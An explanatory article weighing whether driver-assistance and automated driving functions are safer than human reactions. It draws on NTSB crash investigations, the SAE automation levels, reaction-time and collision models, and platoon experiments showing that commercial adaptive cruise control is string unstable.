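# Are automated driving functions safer than human reactions? The evidence, the safety case and the rules

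## What driver assistance and automated driving do, and why they are expected to reduce crashes

Driver assistance and automated driving systems do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. The simplest functions sound a warning or apply the brakes when a collision is close. More capable ones control a car's speed, its distance to the car ahead and its position in the lane while the driver keeps watch. In some cities, robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. All these systems use sensors (cameras and radar, sometimes laser scanners), a computer that interprets the sensor signals, and actuators that work the brakes, accelerator and steering.

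Carmakers sell these functions partly for comfort and partly for safety. The safety argument usually starts with human drivers, who tire, glance at their phones and respond to the same hazard at different speeds on different days, whereas a computer runs the same program every time. The strength of this argument depends on the function, and the functions differ more than their marketing names suggest. The differences are easiest to see by comparing the functions in the same situation.

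### One car and one stopped vehicle

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a motorway at night, and a broken-down vehicle is standing in its lane. The car covers 103 feet (31 metres) every second. It needs about 185 feet to stop under hard braking, plus whatever distance it travels before braking begins. The 185-foot figure follows *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, assumes that the car decelerates at a rate equal to gravity and that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach that rate.

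For an unassisted driver, that extra distance depends on reaction time, which is the time from when the driver could recognise the hazard to when they begin to respond. The NTSB cites an experiment that measured reaction time after drivers had glanced at something inside the car. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none of them crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. At 70 mph, a car travels 51 feet in that extra half-second. If a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds would stop just short of the broken-down vehicle, the same driver reacting in 2 seconds would hit it at about 39 mph.

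A forward collision warning can shorten the driver's reaction time. Its software estimates the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, and sets off a chime and a dashboard light when that time gets too short. The driver must still look up, understand and brake. If the warning comes two seconds before impact and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, only half a second remains for braking.

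When a collision is imminent, automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without waiting for the driver to react, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. It can reduce injuries even when it does not prevent the crash. In an NTSB example, a car travelling at 74 mph starts to brake automatically 146 feet from a stationary vehicle. This cuts the impact speed to about 39 mph and, on the US crash data that the agency cites, lowers the probability of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%.

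Adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane centring work continuously, not just in emergencies. ACC keeps a set speed and a set gap to the car ahead, while lane centring finds the lane markings with a camera and steers between them. Ford sells the pair as BlueCruise on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the car that the NTSB examined. Below 65 mph, a car with both may slow for the broken-down vehicle, but above that speed Ford's ACC does not slow for any vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. The car in the example therefore holds 70 mph towards the obstacle, and the driver gets no warning that ACC will not respond. This is a silent failure, meaning a failure or limit of the automation that the driver must notice without any warning. Either the driver or AEB has to stop the car.

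Because the driver is the safeguard, such cars have a driver monitoring system (DMS). On the Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze and head position. Looking away from the road for five continuous seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than 500 feet, triggers an alert. Further alerts grow more insistent, and finally the car brakes to a crawl or a stop. A 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. The system cannot distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and it does not detect drowsiness or alcohol impairment.

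With conditional automation engaged, the person in the driver's seat may be reading, so the system has to find the stopped vehicle and brake or steer around it without human supervision. If the system detects that it can't handle the situation, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving for several seconds while the person puts the book down. A driverless car has nobody to hand over to, so it must deal with the obstacle itself and, if it cannot continue, come to a safe stop.

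### Why sensors miss a stationary car

Every function in the example depends on the same steps. Sensors pick up signals, and software sorts them into objects and classifies each as, for example, a car, sign or shadow. The software predicts where those objects and the car itself will be over the next few seconds, then warns, brakes, steers or does nothing. A stationary vehicle on a fast road causes problems mainly at the sorting step.

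Radar measures how far away an object is and, from the change in frequency of the echo, how fast it approaches. That speed helps to distinguish a moving vehicle from fixed objects. A car doing 70 mph closes on a lorry doing 50 mph at 20 mph, but on a fixed object straight ahead at 70 mph. Speed does not distinguish a stopped vehicle from fixed objects in the same direction. *RaMOD* (2026), a paper on separating moving objects from the background in radar signals, gives the relative speed of a stationary object as about −v cos θ, where v is the car's own speed, θ is the object's angle from the car's direction of travel, and the minus sign means that the gap is closing. Straight ahead, cos θ is 1, so a broken-down vehicle, the sign behind it and the bridge above it all approach at 70 mph. Direction could in principle tell them apart, but a small radar resolves direction coarsely. With the eight-channel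 antenna in the paper, strong echoes from fixed objects spread into neighbouring directions.

A camera can recognize a car by its shape whether or not the car is moving, but it needs light and contrast. According to the Mach-E owner's manual, detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night. Carmakers therefore combine camera and radar signals, which engineers call sensor fusion, and set a confidence threshold the software must reach before it acts. On the Mach-E, radar alone can trigger a warning about a moving object, but automatic emergency braking (AEB) requires high confidence from radar and camera together.

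Setting that threshold involves a trade-off between missing stopped vehicles and braking unnecessarily. A car passes far more signs, bridges and barriers than stopped vehicles in its own lane, so even a low error rate would cause regular hard braking for no reason, alarming the drivers behind. Ford gave the NTSB this reason for the 65 mph cut-off in its ACC, and added that the system is more likely to choose the wrong target at long range, and therefore at high speed. Ford also told the agency that it would not expect current radar-and-camera AEB to respond to a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of two fatal crashes in 2024, which happened at night and at motorway speed. In one of them, the fused sensors registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact and the software did not request braking. Better sensors and software can improve this trade-off. From September 2029, a US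 standard will require AEB on most new cars to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including in the dark.

Prediction is also difficult when the car ahead swerves out of the lane at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. The software then has perhaps two seconds to stop tracking the first car and recognise the stationary one, which human drivers also find hard.

### The SAE levels and the break between Level 2 and Level 3

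Engineers and regulators classify these functions using a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over at the system's limits | With a stopped vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: warnings, AEB | Driver | Driver | Driver | The function may warn or brake briefly |
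| 1: ACC or lane centring alone | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | ACC may slow the car; the driver must check |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | The same, with the steering automated too |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Human, on request | The system must respond, or request a takeover in good time |
| 4: driverless operation | System | System | System | The system must respond, and reach a safe stop if it cannot go on |
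| 5: full automation | System | System | System | As Level 4, on any road a human could manage |

The scale describes how the human and the system divide the work of driving, not how well the system performs. SAE International stresses that a level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one car can be at Level 0 in town and Level 2 on the motorway. The manufacturer assigns the level, which describes the role the human is supposed to play, so someone who ignores the road while ACC is on still counts as the driver. AEB and warnings are Level 0, however advanced they are, because they act only briefly and leave the driver's job unchanged. In everyday usage "driver assistance" covers Levels 0 to 2, but SAE uses the name only for Level 1.

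The most important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 the human must supervise, which SAE International defines as monitoring the automation, correcting it when it goes wrong and watching for everything it cannot handle. At Level 3 the human need only be receptive, meaning able to respond to a takeover request or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having watched it. The law mostly follows the same boundary, and the driver is responsible for the driving at Level 2.

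A missed detection is more dangerous at Level 3 than at Level 2. If Level 2 software fails to register a stopped vehicle, the driver is supposed to be watching the road, but at Level 3 the same miss produces no takeover request and the driver may not be looking. A late detection is hardly better, because a car at 70 mph travels more than 500 feet during a handover with five seconds' notice. A Level 3 system therefore has to detect hazards far more reliably than a Level 2 system to be as safe, even though the two may feel identical to the driver.

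Manufacturers manage this partly by restricting where a function works. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they design it, such as motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, or one mapped city district. SAE requires Level 3 and 4 features to engage only within their ODD, but does not require this of Level 2 features. Ford's hands-free mode works only on mapped motorways and up to 80 mph, but the hands-on version has no restriction on road type and works up to 113 mph.

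Most of the systems carmakers sell to private buyers are still Level 2 or below, so drivers must watch the road even when they can take their hands off the wheel. A new Mercedes system drives from start to destination in cities, but it remains Level 2 and the driver must pay attention throughout (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*). General Motors plans to offer its first "eyes-off" system in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and aims for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Driverless cars already operate as taxis. *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (Walford, 2026) describes a newly opened service on the Las Vegas Strip and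 robotaxi fleets growing on three continents.

### The argument in three claims

A common argument for driver assistance and automated driving is that human error plays a part in more than 90% of fatal crashes, so removing the human driver should prevent about 90% of them. *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018), a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body at the OECD, calls this inference untested and gives good reasons to doubt it. Investigators often infer human error from the absence of a mechanical or road defect, and their methods vary so much that estimates of the share of crashes involving fatigue range from under 5% to nearly 40%. A confusing junction can lead to a crash that is recorded as the driver's mistake. Pedestrians and cyclists will also keep making errors even if cars drive themselves.

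The argument from reactions is narrower, and easier to test. It concerns one kind of human failing, the spread of reaction times and responses across drivers and across occasions, which engineers call stochasticity. (Speeding is an error too, but a speeding driver may react as promptly as anyone.) It consists of three claims:

1. Drivers' reactions vary, from person to person and from moment to moment.
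2. That variation causes crashes.
3. Automation reduces the variation without adding new failures of its own.

The International Transport Forum reproduces a comparison of humans and machines derived from a list Fitts drew up in 1951. It rates humans as slow and variable, and machines as fast and highly consistent, especially in tasks that need constant vigilance. It also rates machines as worse than humans at handling ambiguous patterns and highly variable scenes. The Forum names three ways an automated car can crash: the human and the machine fail to interact correctly, a sensor misses or misidentifies something important, or the car meets a situation its programmers did not foresee.

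So a function may support one claim but not another. AEB responds without a human's delay, but it is also consistent in its mistakes. If its confidence threshold rules out dark, stationary vehicles at motorway speed, it will miss nearly all of them, where human drivers would miss some. In both of the fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated, the driver just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicle, though one of those drivers then lost control and hit the barriers.

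In partial automation, ACC and lane centring probably make speed and following distance more uniform in ordinary driving. When they reach a limit, however, a supervising human has to react, and may do so more slowly and erratically than someone who has been driving all along. UDV's *Automated driving*, from the German insurers' accident researchers, explains this with the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that people perform demanding tasks best at a moderate level of arousal. Watching a Level 2 system on an empty motorway leaves drivers under-stimulated, and a sudden takeover request at Level 3 may overload them. This mechanism is plausible, but it is not a measurement of crashes. The NTSB regards the safety benefits of collision warnings and AEB as established, and those of Level 2 systems as questionable.

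Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that reactions vary, researchers can time many drivers, each more than once, as they meet the same hazard in a simulator or on a track, then check whether in-car recordings show the same spread in ordinary traffic. Showing that the variation causes crashes is harder, because people who react late may also drink, speed or follow too closely. Researchers can change the spread of reactions in a mathematical model while holding everything else fixed, run experiments with lines of cars to trace how one late response passes down the line, and use recordings of real crashes and near-crashes to test whether late reactions preceded them. The best evidence on whether automation reduces crashes is a comparison of crash rates between similar cars on similar roads, with and without the function, using crash and insurance records or the mileage of driverless fleets.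 These comparisons show only the net effect of the crashes a function prevents and those it adds. Finding a new kind of failure requires investigating individual crashes, and a few cases cannot establish how common it is.

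## Models of how variable reactions lead to collisions

Mathematical models show how a late reaction leads to a crash, and how much the spread of reactions matters compared with the average. Their weak point is how they represent drivers. The simplest models treat reaction time as a fixed property of a person, which recordings of real emergencies contradict.

### The collision condition

Suppose two cars travel in one lane at the same speed v. The second follows at a time gap T, so the distance between them is vT. The front car brakes to a standstill at a constant deceleration b. The driver behind starts braking equally hard after a reaction time r.

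The front car needs v²/2b of road to stop. The car behind needs the same v²/2b, plus the distance vr that it covers before its driver brakes, and it has vT more road available than the front car. So it hits the front car when vr is greater than vT, or simply when

r > T

Under these assumptions, whether the cars collide doesn't depend on their speed or braking strength. A two-second gap protects a driver who reacts in 1.9 seconds at 30 mph or 70 mph, on wet or dry roads. Higher speed does make a crash worse. If both cars brake at a rate equal to gravity, a driver at 70 mph who reacts a tenth of a second too late hits the front car at about 18 mph.

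If the cars brake at different rates, the condition gains a term:

r > T + (v/2)(1/b_L − 1/b_F)

Here b_L is the leader's deceleration and b_F the follower's, and the formula holds as long as the follower stops after the leader. At 70 mph, a follower who brakes at only 7 m/s² behind a car braking at 8 m/s² loses 0.28 seconds, so a 1.5-second gap leaves only 1.22 seconds to react. A follower who brakes harder than the leader gains time.

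### What the spread of reaction times does

Models of variable reaction times often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the reaction time follows a bell curve. Its values are always positive, and it has a longer tail on the slow side than on the fast side, as measured reaction times do. With a median of 1.0 second and a log standard deviation of 0.4, 95% of reactions fall between 0.46 and 2.19 seconds. With a log standard deviation of 0.2, that range narrows to between 0.68 and 1.48 seconds. The chance of a collision is then the chance that r exceeds T, which is 1 − Φ(ln T / s), where s is the log standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

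| Time gap | Collision chance, wide spread (s = 0.4) | Collision chance, narrow spread (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | 4.2% | 0.03% |
| 1.5 seconds | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 seconds | 71% | 87% |

These numbers are illustrative and do not measure the risk of a journey, because they apply only when the car in front makes an unexpected full stop, which is rare.

At a two-second gap, halving the spread of reaction times cuts the collision chance by a factor of about 160, even though the typical reaction is no faster. To get the same benefit from speed alone, the median would have to fall from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds. This is the strongest case for uniform reactions, because an average reaction is fast enough to avoid a collision at this gap and only the slowest reactions lead to crashes.

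With a 1.5-second gap, the benefit of a narrower spread of reaction times shrinks to a factor of seven, and with a 0.8-second gap, a narrower spread makes collisions more likely. When the gap is shorter than the typical reaction time, only unusually quick reactions avoid a crash, and a narrow spread removes those quick reactions. A machine with uniform reactions helps only if it keeps a gap longer than its reaction time.

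*Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) gives a mean time gap of 1.42 seconds for drivers following another car on US highways, with the middle half of drivers between 1.3 and 1.6 seconds. At 1.42 seconds, the two spreads give collision chances of about 19% and 4%. Appert-Rolland writes in *Accidents in platoons* that gaps in dense traffic are often shorter than drivers' reaction times. Drivers mostly avoid collisions at these gaps because they look past the car in front and see trouble coming, which the two-car model leaves out.

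### When the machine misses the hazard

The narrow-spread figure describes a machine that always notices the front car braking. Real ones sometimes don't. Let q be the share of hazards that the machine misses, and let f be the probability that the supervising driver then fails to step in. If N is the collision chance when the machine works, the total is

P = qf + (1 − q)N

This comparison uses the wide-spread driver at a two-second gap as the baseline (4.2%) and the narrow-spread figure as N (0.03%). If the supervisor fails nine times in ten, the machine loses its whole advantage once q reaches about 4.6%. If the supervisor fails three times in ten, that happens at about 14%. The section on track and simulator tests reports how often real supervisors fail.

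The break-even miss rate is roughly the baseline risk divided by f, so it depends heavily on how good the unassisted driver would have been. If that driver would hit only one hazard in a thousand, a machine backed by the nine-in-ten supervisor has to miss fewer than one in a thousand to be safer. The value of f also has to be estimated from the occasions when the machine misses. Supervisors who do well in general may do badly then, because the darkness that defeats the camera also defeats them or because they have stopped looking after hours of faultless driving.

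Missed hazards matter much less with AEB because the driver is still driving, so a collision requires the driver to be late *and* the system to miss the hazard. An AEB system that misses half of all hazards still prevents nearly half of the collisions, provided drivers don't pay less attention because they have it. (Unnecessary braking is a separate problem.) A miss rate that is tolerable in AEB could therefore make a supervised Level 2 system more dangerous than an ordinary driver, even if the sensors and software were identical.

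### A line of cars shares its stopping distance

Most rear-end crashes on busy roads involve more than two cars. Brill (1972) analysed a line of cars in *A Car-Following Model Relating Reaction Times and Temporal Headways to Accident Frequency*. His model adds up the differences between each driver's reaction time and time gap, and a collision happens when the running total gets too large.

*Investigating the Relationship between Freeway Rear-end Crash Rates and Macroscopically Modelled Reaction Time* (2020) describes a later version, by Chatterjee and Davis, in which a line of cars shares the first car's stopping distance. Suppose the first car brakes gently and each driver behind brakes only as hard as necessary. A driver whose reaction time is longer than the time gap has to brake harder than the car in front, which uses up some of the shared distance. A driver who reacts faster than the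 gap gives some back. At 70 mph, if the first car slows at 4 m/s² and no car can brake harder than 8 m/s², the drivers' reaction times can exceed their time gaps by a net total of about two seconds. The first car to take the total past that limit crashes.

Mathematically, the running total is a random walk and the collision is the gambler's ruin. Let m be the amount by which the average gap exceeds the average reaction time, V the variance of the difference between them, and c the budget. The standard diffusion approximation for the chance that a long line ever exceeds its budget is

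P ≈ exp(−2mc/V)

Brill's central result is that adding a fixed amount to the mean reaction time multiplies the collision probability by a fixed factor, because m sits inside an exponential. Suppose drivers react in 1.0 second on average and keep 1.4-second gaps, the difference between gap and reaction time has a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds, and the budget is two seconds. The collision probability is then about 1.2%. If everyone reacts a tenth of a second sooner, it falls to about 0.4%. Halving the variance instead squares the original probability, reducing it to about 0.01%. If the average reaction time is longer than the average gap, a collision is certain in a long enough line of cars.

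In Brill's model, a driver's slow reaction can also cause a crash further back in the line. The third driver may look down for a moment, then brake very hard and stop in time, while the sixth driver, who reacts normally, crashes because there is too little distance left to stop. An investigator would find nothing wrong with the third driver, who hit nobody. Crash records therefore probably understate the harm that slow reactions do, and one car with quick, consistent reactions can protect the cars behind it. The model assumes that drivers' delays are independent. Real lines of cars also pass speed disturbances backwards as waves, which the next section examines.

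### How heavy is the tail?

In all these calculations, the crashes come from the rare slow reactions, which are the hardest to measure. Suppose the narrow-spread driver above looks away for three seconds in one of every 200 hazards. At a two-second gap, the collision chance rises from 0.03% to about 0.5%, yet a sample of a few dozen reactions would probably not include a lapse.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, looked for the tail in recorded traffic. They trained a neural network to predict a car's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation for that prediction. They then divided each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation to get a score, z. If the scores followed a standard Gaussian (a bell curve), |z| would exceed 5 less than once in a million moments. In the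 data it happened far more often, and the scores fitted what Chen and colleagues call a shifted power law:

|z| = a(δ^k − 1), or equivalently δ = (1 + |z|/a)^(1/k)

Here δ is the share of moments with a score beyond |z|, the positive number a sets the scale, and the negative number k sets the thickness of the tail. The tail gets thinner as k approaches zero.

The human data came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and from CitySim, which covers US intersections and a Chinese motorway. The automated data came from the self-driving cars in the Waymo and Argoverse 2 collections and from four datasets made up mostly of cars using ACC (MicroSimACC, CATS, OpenACC and Central Ohio). The formula fitted the data with an average R² of about 0.97. On average, the Gaussian model understated the frequency of scores beyond 5 by a factor of 71,000. For the power law, the ratio of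 observed to predicted frequency was 0.88, close to the ideal of 1.

That factor of 71,000 overstates how heavy the tail is, because much of it comes from the network predicting too narrow a spread. Chen and colleagues also fit the formula with the parameter a fixed at 5, which gives an average k of about −0.21. A distribution with those values has a standard deviation of about 2.2, not 1, so the network's predicted spread was less than half the correct width. A Gaussian with the correct width would put about 2% of moments beyond 5, against roughly 4% for the power law. The tail is still heavy, since the power law puts about one moment in 2,000 beyond 20 and the Gaussian puts practically none there.

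Chen and colleagues also put both distributions into a traffic simulator. With Gaussian errors, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With power-law errors, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a real rate of about 2. This agreement is uncertain because the test statistic for the comparison implies only about four simulated crashes.

The tails of human and automated driving were nearly identical, with average k values of −0.210 and −0.209, so a computer does not necessarily drive uniformly just because it runs the same program every time. The similar values do not show that automated cars are as erratic as people, because the score divides each error by the spread predicted for that car, and a car with half the absolute variation can have the same k. An unexpected acceleration is also not a reaction time, since it includes the driver's changes of mind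 and any errors in the recorded trajectories. Engineers can design a car to drive uniformly. A test car whose acceleration followed a simple fixed rule had a k of −0.127, a distinctly thinner tail.

An older simulation suggests that random errors alone don't capture how drivers respond to danger. In *Development and Validation of an Errorable Car-Following Driver Model*, Yang, Peng and colleagues (2008) built a simulated driver from recordings of 78 people over 83,000 miles of driving. They added random distractions, during which the driver's controls freeze, and a delay that varies over time. The simulated driver had 25 crashes in eight million miles, about twice the real rate of rear-end crashes. They suggest that the model crashes too often because nothing in it prompts the driver when a crash is near, whereas real drivers brake sooner and harder when the danger is obvious.

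### Reaction time depends on the situation

Road designers and forensic experts long used standard reaction times. In an influential 2000 review, Green gave reaction times of 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for events that the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for common signals such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for surprises. Summala replied that drivers react to complete surprises within a second if the situation is urgent enough.

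Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, tested this on recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, lorries and buses. They measured looming, the rate at which the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view divided by its apparent size. Looming is roughly the inverse of the time to collision, so 0.2 per second means about five seconds to impact at current speeds.

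In 142 cases, the driver looked back at the road only after looming had passed 0.2. All but one of these drivers began braking within a second, and the average was 0.42 seconds. They responded faster in more urgent situations. Responses varied far more among the 122 drivers who were watching the road as the danger grew. Of these, 80 braked within a second after looming reached 0.2, 20 braked before that point, and 22 braked more than a second after it.

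On this evidence, the traditional 1.5-second reaction time is mostly the time the situation takes to become threatening, plus a fairly quick response, rather than the time a brain needs to process a signal. Often there is no clear moment from which to measure the reaction. In 59% of the events in this analysis, the brake lights ahead were on throughout, so the driver cannot have been responding to their coming on.

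This data set leaves out drivers who avoided trouble by braking early, so it may make braking look more closely tied to urgency than it is. Markkula and colleagues accept that some of this bias exists, but note that their model, fitted to the recordings, also explains 73% of the variation in average reaction time across four simulator experiments, where no such selection occurs. This is a good answer, although it rests on only four averages.

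Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, a team at the driverless-car company Waymo, add that what counts is surprise. A driver closing in on a car that is signalling to leave the motorway sees plenty of looming and does nothing, because the car should soon be gone. The conflict begins when it stops instead. In their method, trained annotators mark the first surprising evidence and the moment when the danger has become unmistakable. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. In 36 real crashes and near-crashes with attentive, unimpaired drivers, the best-fitting line was

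response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

Drivers therefore take about 0.63 seconds, half of Green's figure for brake lights, to respond to a hazard that appears all at once, and may take several seconds to respond to one that develops slowly. Average response times in the same four simulator experiments ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, and the formula explained 62% of that variation. Waymo wants to use such a model as a benchmark for its own cars, a use discussed in the section on safety cases.

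This changes the worked example, because the reaction time r and the gap T are not independent. Drivers with more room take longer to react. The average reaction time was 1.04 seconds in an experiment with a 1.3-second gap and 3.16 seconds in one with a 2.5-second gap. Using the same reaction times at every gap, as the table above does, therefore exaggerates the protection that a longer gap gives. An average reaction of 3.16 seconds did not have to cause a crash at a 2.5-second gap, because the leader, travelling at 90 km/h, braked at only 0.55 g. By the condition for unequal braking, a follower who can brake at 0.9 g has about 3.4 seconds to react, so most of the "slow" reaction was delay that the situation allowed.

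Psychologists explain variable reaction times with evidence accumulation models. Noisy evidence that braking is necessary builds up in the driver's mind, and the driver starts to brake when the total reaches a boundary. In the simplest version, where evidence arrives at a steady average rate, the average time to reach the boundary is inversely proportional to that rate, and the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the rate to the power of 1.5. Doubling the rate therefore halves the average time and divides the standard deviation by about 2.8. This would explain why drivers who look up to find a vehicle filling the windscreen all brake after about the same delay, while the delay varies widely among drivers who watch a slow approach.

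*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. In several comparisons, models that accumulate evidence did better than those with a fixed delay or a simple threshold, but they do not consistently beat other kinds. Most of the publications that estimated parameters pooled all their participants, and most did not test their models on new data. Pooling is a particular problem here because it mixes differences between drivers with moment-to-moment variation in each driver's reactions. The argument for automation relies on both kinds of variation, and they call for different remedies.

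Much randomness remains, but it comes from different sources than in the simple model. In Engström and colleagues' data, the correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so urgency explained only about 30% of the variation between individual events. The rest combines noise in the driver, different expectations and annotation errors. The other large source of chance is where the driver happens to be looking. In Markkula and colleagues' recordings, more than half of the drivers in the timing analysis were looking away as the danger built up, and their delay was mainly the time before they looked back at the road, not slow braking afterwards.

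This changes the emphasis of the argument from reactions but doesn't refute it. A machine's most valuable advantage over a person is probably that it never looks away, rather than that it responds faster or more consistently to something both can see. A driver who is already watching an urgent hazard responds in well under a second, so a machine can gain only a few tenths of a second. Keeping a longer gap to the vehicle ahead may help more.

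### How many crashes would better reactions prevent?

The claim that automation could prevent 90% of crashes is also a model, though a crude one, based on the share of crashes that involve human error. The International Transport Forum lists studies going back to 1975, a US government figure of 94% of fatal crashes in 2015, and a study of in-car recordings that found human error in nearly 90% of more than 1,000 crashes. Besides the unreliable coding described in the first section, the Forum objects to the assumption that these crashes would not have happened without the error. A crash can have several causes, and it may still occur with one of them removed.

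*Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a crash from a US government survey in which a 1993 Toyota Camry skidded on standing water on a downhill bend and hit a utility pole. Investigators gave the immediate reason as rear tyres with no tread left, and listed driving too fast for the conditions as an associated factor. The crash is a vehicle failure if classified by its immediate reason, but it also involves a bad decision if contributing factors are counted. Faster reactions would probably not have helped, because the car was already sliding.

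Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) give a better estimate from the same survey in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*. The three researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, examined the contributing factors in 5,471 police-reported crashes from 2005 to 2007. They sorted driver errors into five types: sensing and perceiving, predicting what others will do, planning and deciding, carrying out a manoeuvre, and incapacitation through alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep. They then asked which crashes would be prevented if cars had superior perception and could not be incapacitated, but otherwise made the same choices as people.

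Errors of sensing and perceiving alone accounted for 23% of crashes and incapacitation for 10%, so 33% could be avoided. Among the 67% that could remain, planning and deciding errors contributed to 41% of all crashes, poor execution to 23% and wrong predictions to 17%, with some crashes in more than one group. Speeding contributed to 23% of all crashes and illegal manoeuvres to 15%, and drivers who speed or run red lights mostly do so deliberately.

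The true share could be higher or lower than 33%. The estimate is optimistic because, as IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains, it assumes that every vehicle on the road drives itself, that sensors work perfectly and that systems never malfunction. It also doesn't apply to Level 2 cars, where a human still has to notice what the sensors miss. But it leaves out every crash that combined a perception error with some other error, and earlier detection would have prevented some of those too. By the collision condition, a driver following at 80 mph in a 65 mph zone still stops in time if the reaction time is shorter than the time gap. Designers also need not copy human choices, and a car that obeys the speed limit removes a cause of crashes unrelated to reactions.

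The estimate is also for crashes, not deaths. The survey left out the hours from midnight to 6 a.m., when drunk and drowsy driving is common, and the International Transport Forum cites impairment as a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes. Automation that eliminated drunk driving would therefore probably prevent a larger share of deaths than the estimated 10% of crashes.

In the survey, investigators recorded following too closely as a factor in only 3% of crashes. Yet in the worked example, a driver whose reaction times vary widely and who follows at the ordinary highway gap of 1.4 seconds has roughly a one-in-five chance of hitting a car that stops without warning. Investigators are unlikely to record a normal gap as an error, so some of the crashes attributed to late recognition were probably also due to short gaps. A car that kept a longer gap would have prevented those crashes without reacting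 any faster.

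## Experiments with lines of cars

On a busy motorway, one driver's late braking affects everyone behind, so removing the variation in human reactions might make traffic smoother and more predictable. Researchers have tested this with lines of cars, some with human drivers and some on adaptive cruise control (ACC), by recording how a small change of speed travels from the front of the line to the back.

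### How a dip in speed grows or shrinks

Suppose eight cars follow one another at 50 mph and the first slows to 44 mph. If each car behind slows by about 23% more than the car in front of it did, the 6 mph drop grows to 7, 9, 11, 14, 17, 20 and finally 25 mph, so the last car slows to half its original speed. If each car instead slows by 20% less than the one in front, the last car loses little more than 1 mph. The second line is string stable, meaning that a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car. The first line is string unstable, and if it is long enough, the cars at the back stop for no reason their drivers can see.

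A delayed reaction makes a drop in speed grow as it passes down a line of cars. For every second that the second car stays at 50 mph behind a car doing 44 mph, the gap between them shrinks by about 9 feet. To regain that distance, the second car has to drop below 44 mph for a while, and the third car then has to slow even more. A driver who sees brake lights three cars ahead can ease off before the gap shrinks, and a driver with room to spare can let the gap shrink and slow down less.

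A common model of ACC shows what a designer can change. The car's acceleration is

k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed standstill distance plus the distance the car covers in T seconds at its present speed. The numbers k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to an error in its gap and to a difference in speed. If the system detects changes ahead with a delay of d seconds, a line of identical cars is string stable when

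k₁T² + 2k₂T − 2d(k₁T + k₂) ≥ 2

The left side increases with a longer time gap and decreases with a longer delay. It also increases with a stronger response to speed differences if the time gap is longer than the delay.

### Commercial ACC made the dip grow

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, fitted this model to seven different 2018 cars from two manufacturers. Over more than 1,200 miles of tests, a lead car changed speed in steps while the test car followed using ACC, and GPS receivers recorded both cars. The fitted time gaps ranged from 0.54 to 2.05 seconds and the delays from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

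The instability arises mainly because these cars respond too weakly to speed differences for the gaps they keep, not because of the delays. Even with d set to zero, the left side of the condition is between 0.3 and 0.9 for the 14 combinations of car and setting, well below the required 2, so faster sensors alone would not make the cars stable. One of the paper's examples, a car with a 1.5-second gap, a 0.1-second delay, and k₁ and k₂ both equal to 0.2, is unstable. Raising k₂ to 0.6 would make it stable, though probably with a jerkier ride.

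Gunter and colleagues then checked the result on a real line of cars. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and seven identical cars followed on ACC at their shortest gap setting. The 6 mph drop in speed grew to 25 mph, as in the example above. The last car fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, so its driver had to take over during the sharpest slowdown in the line.

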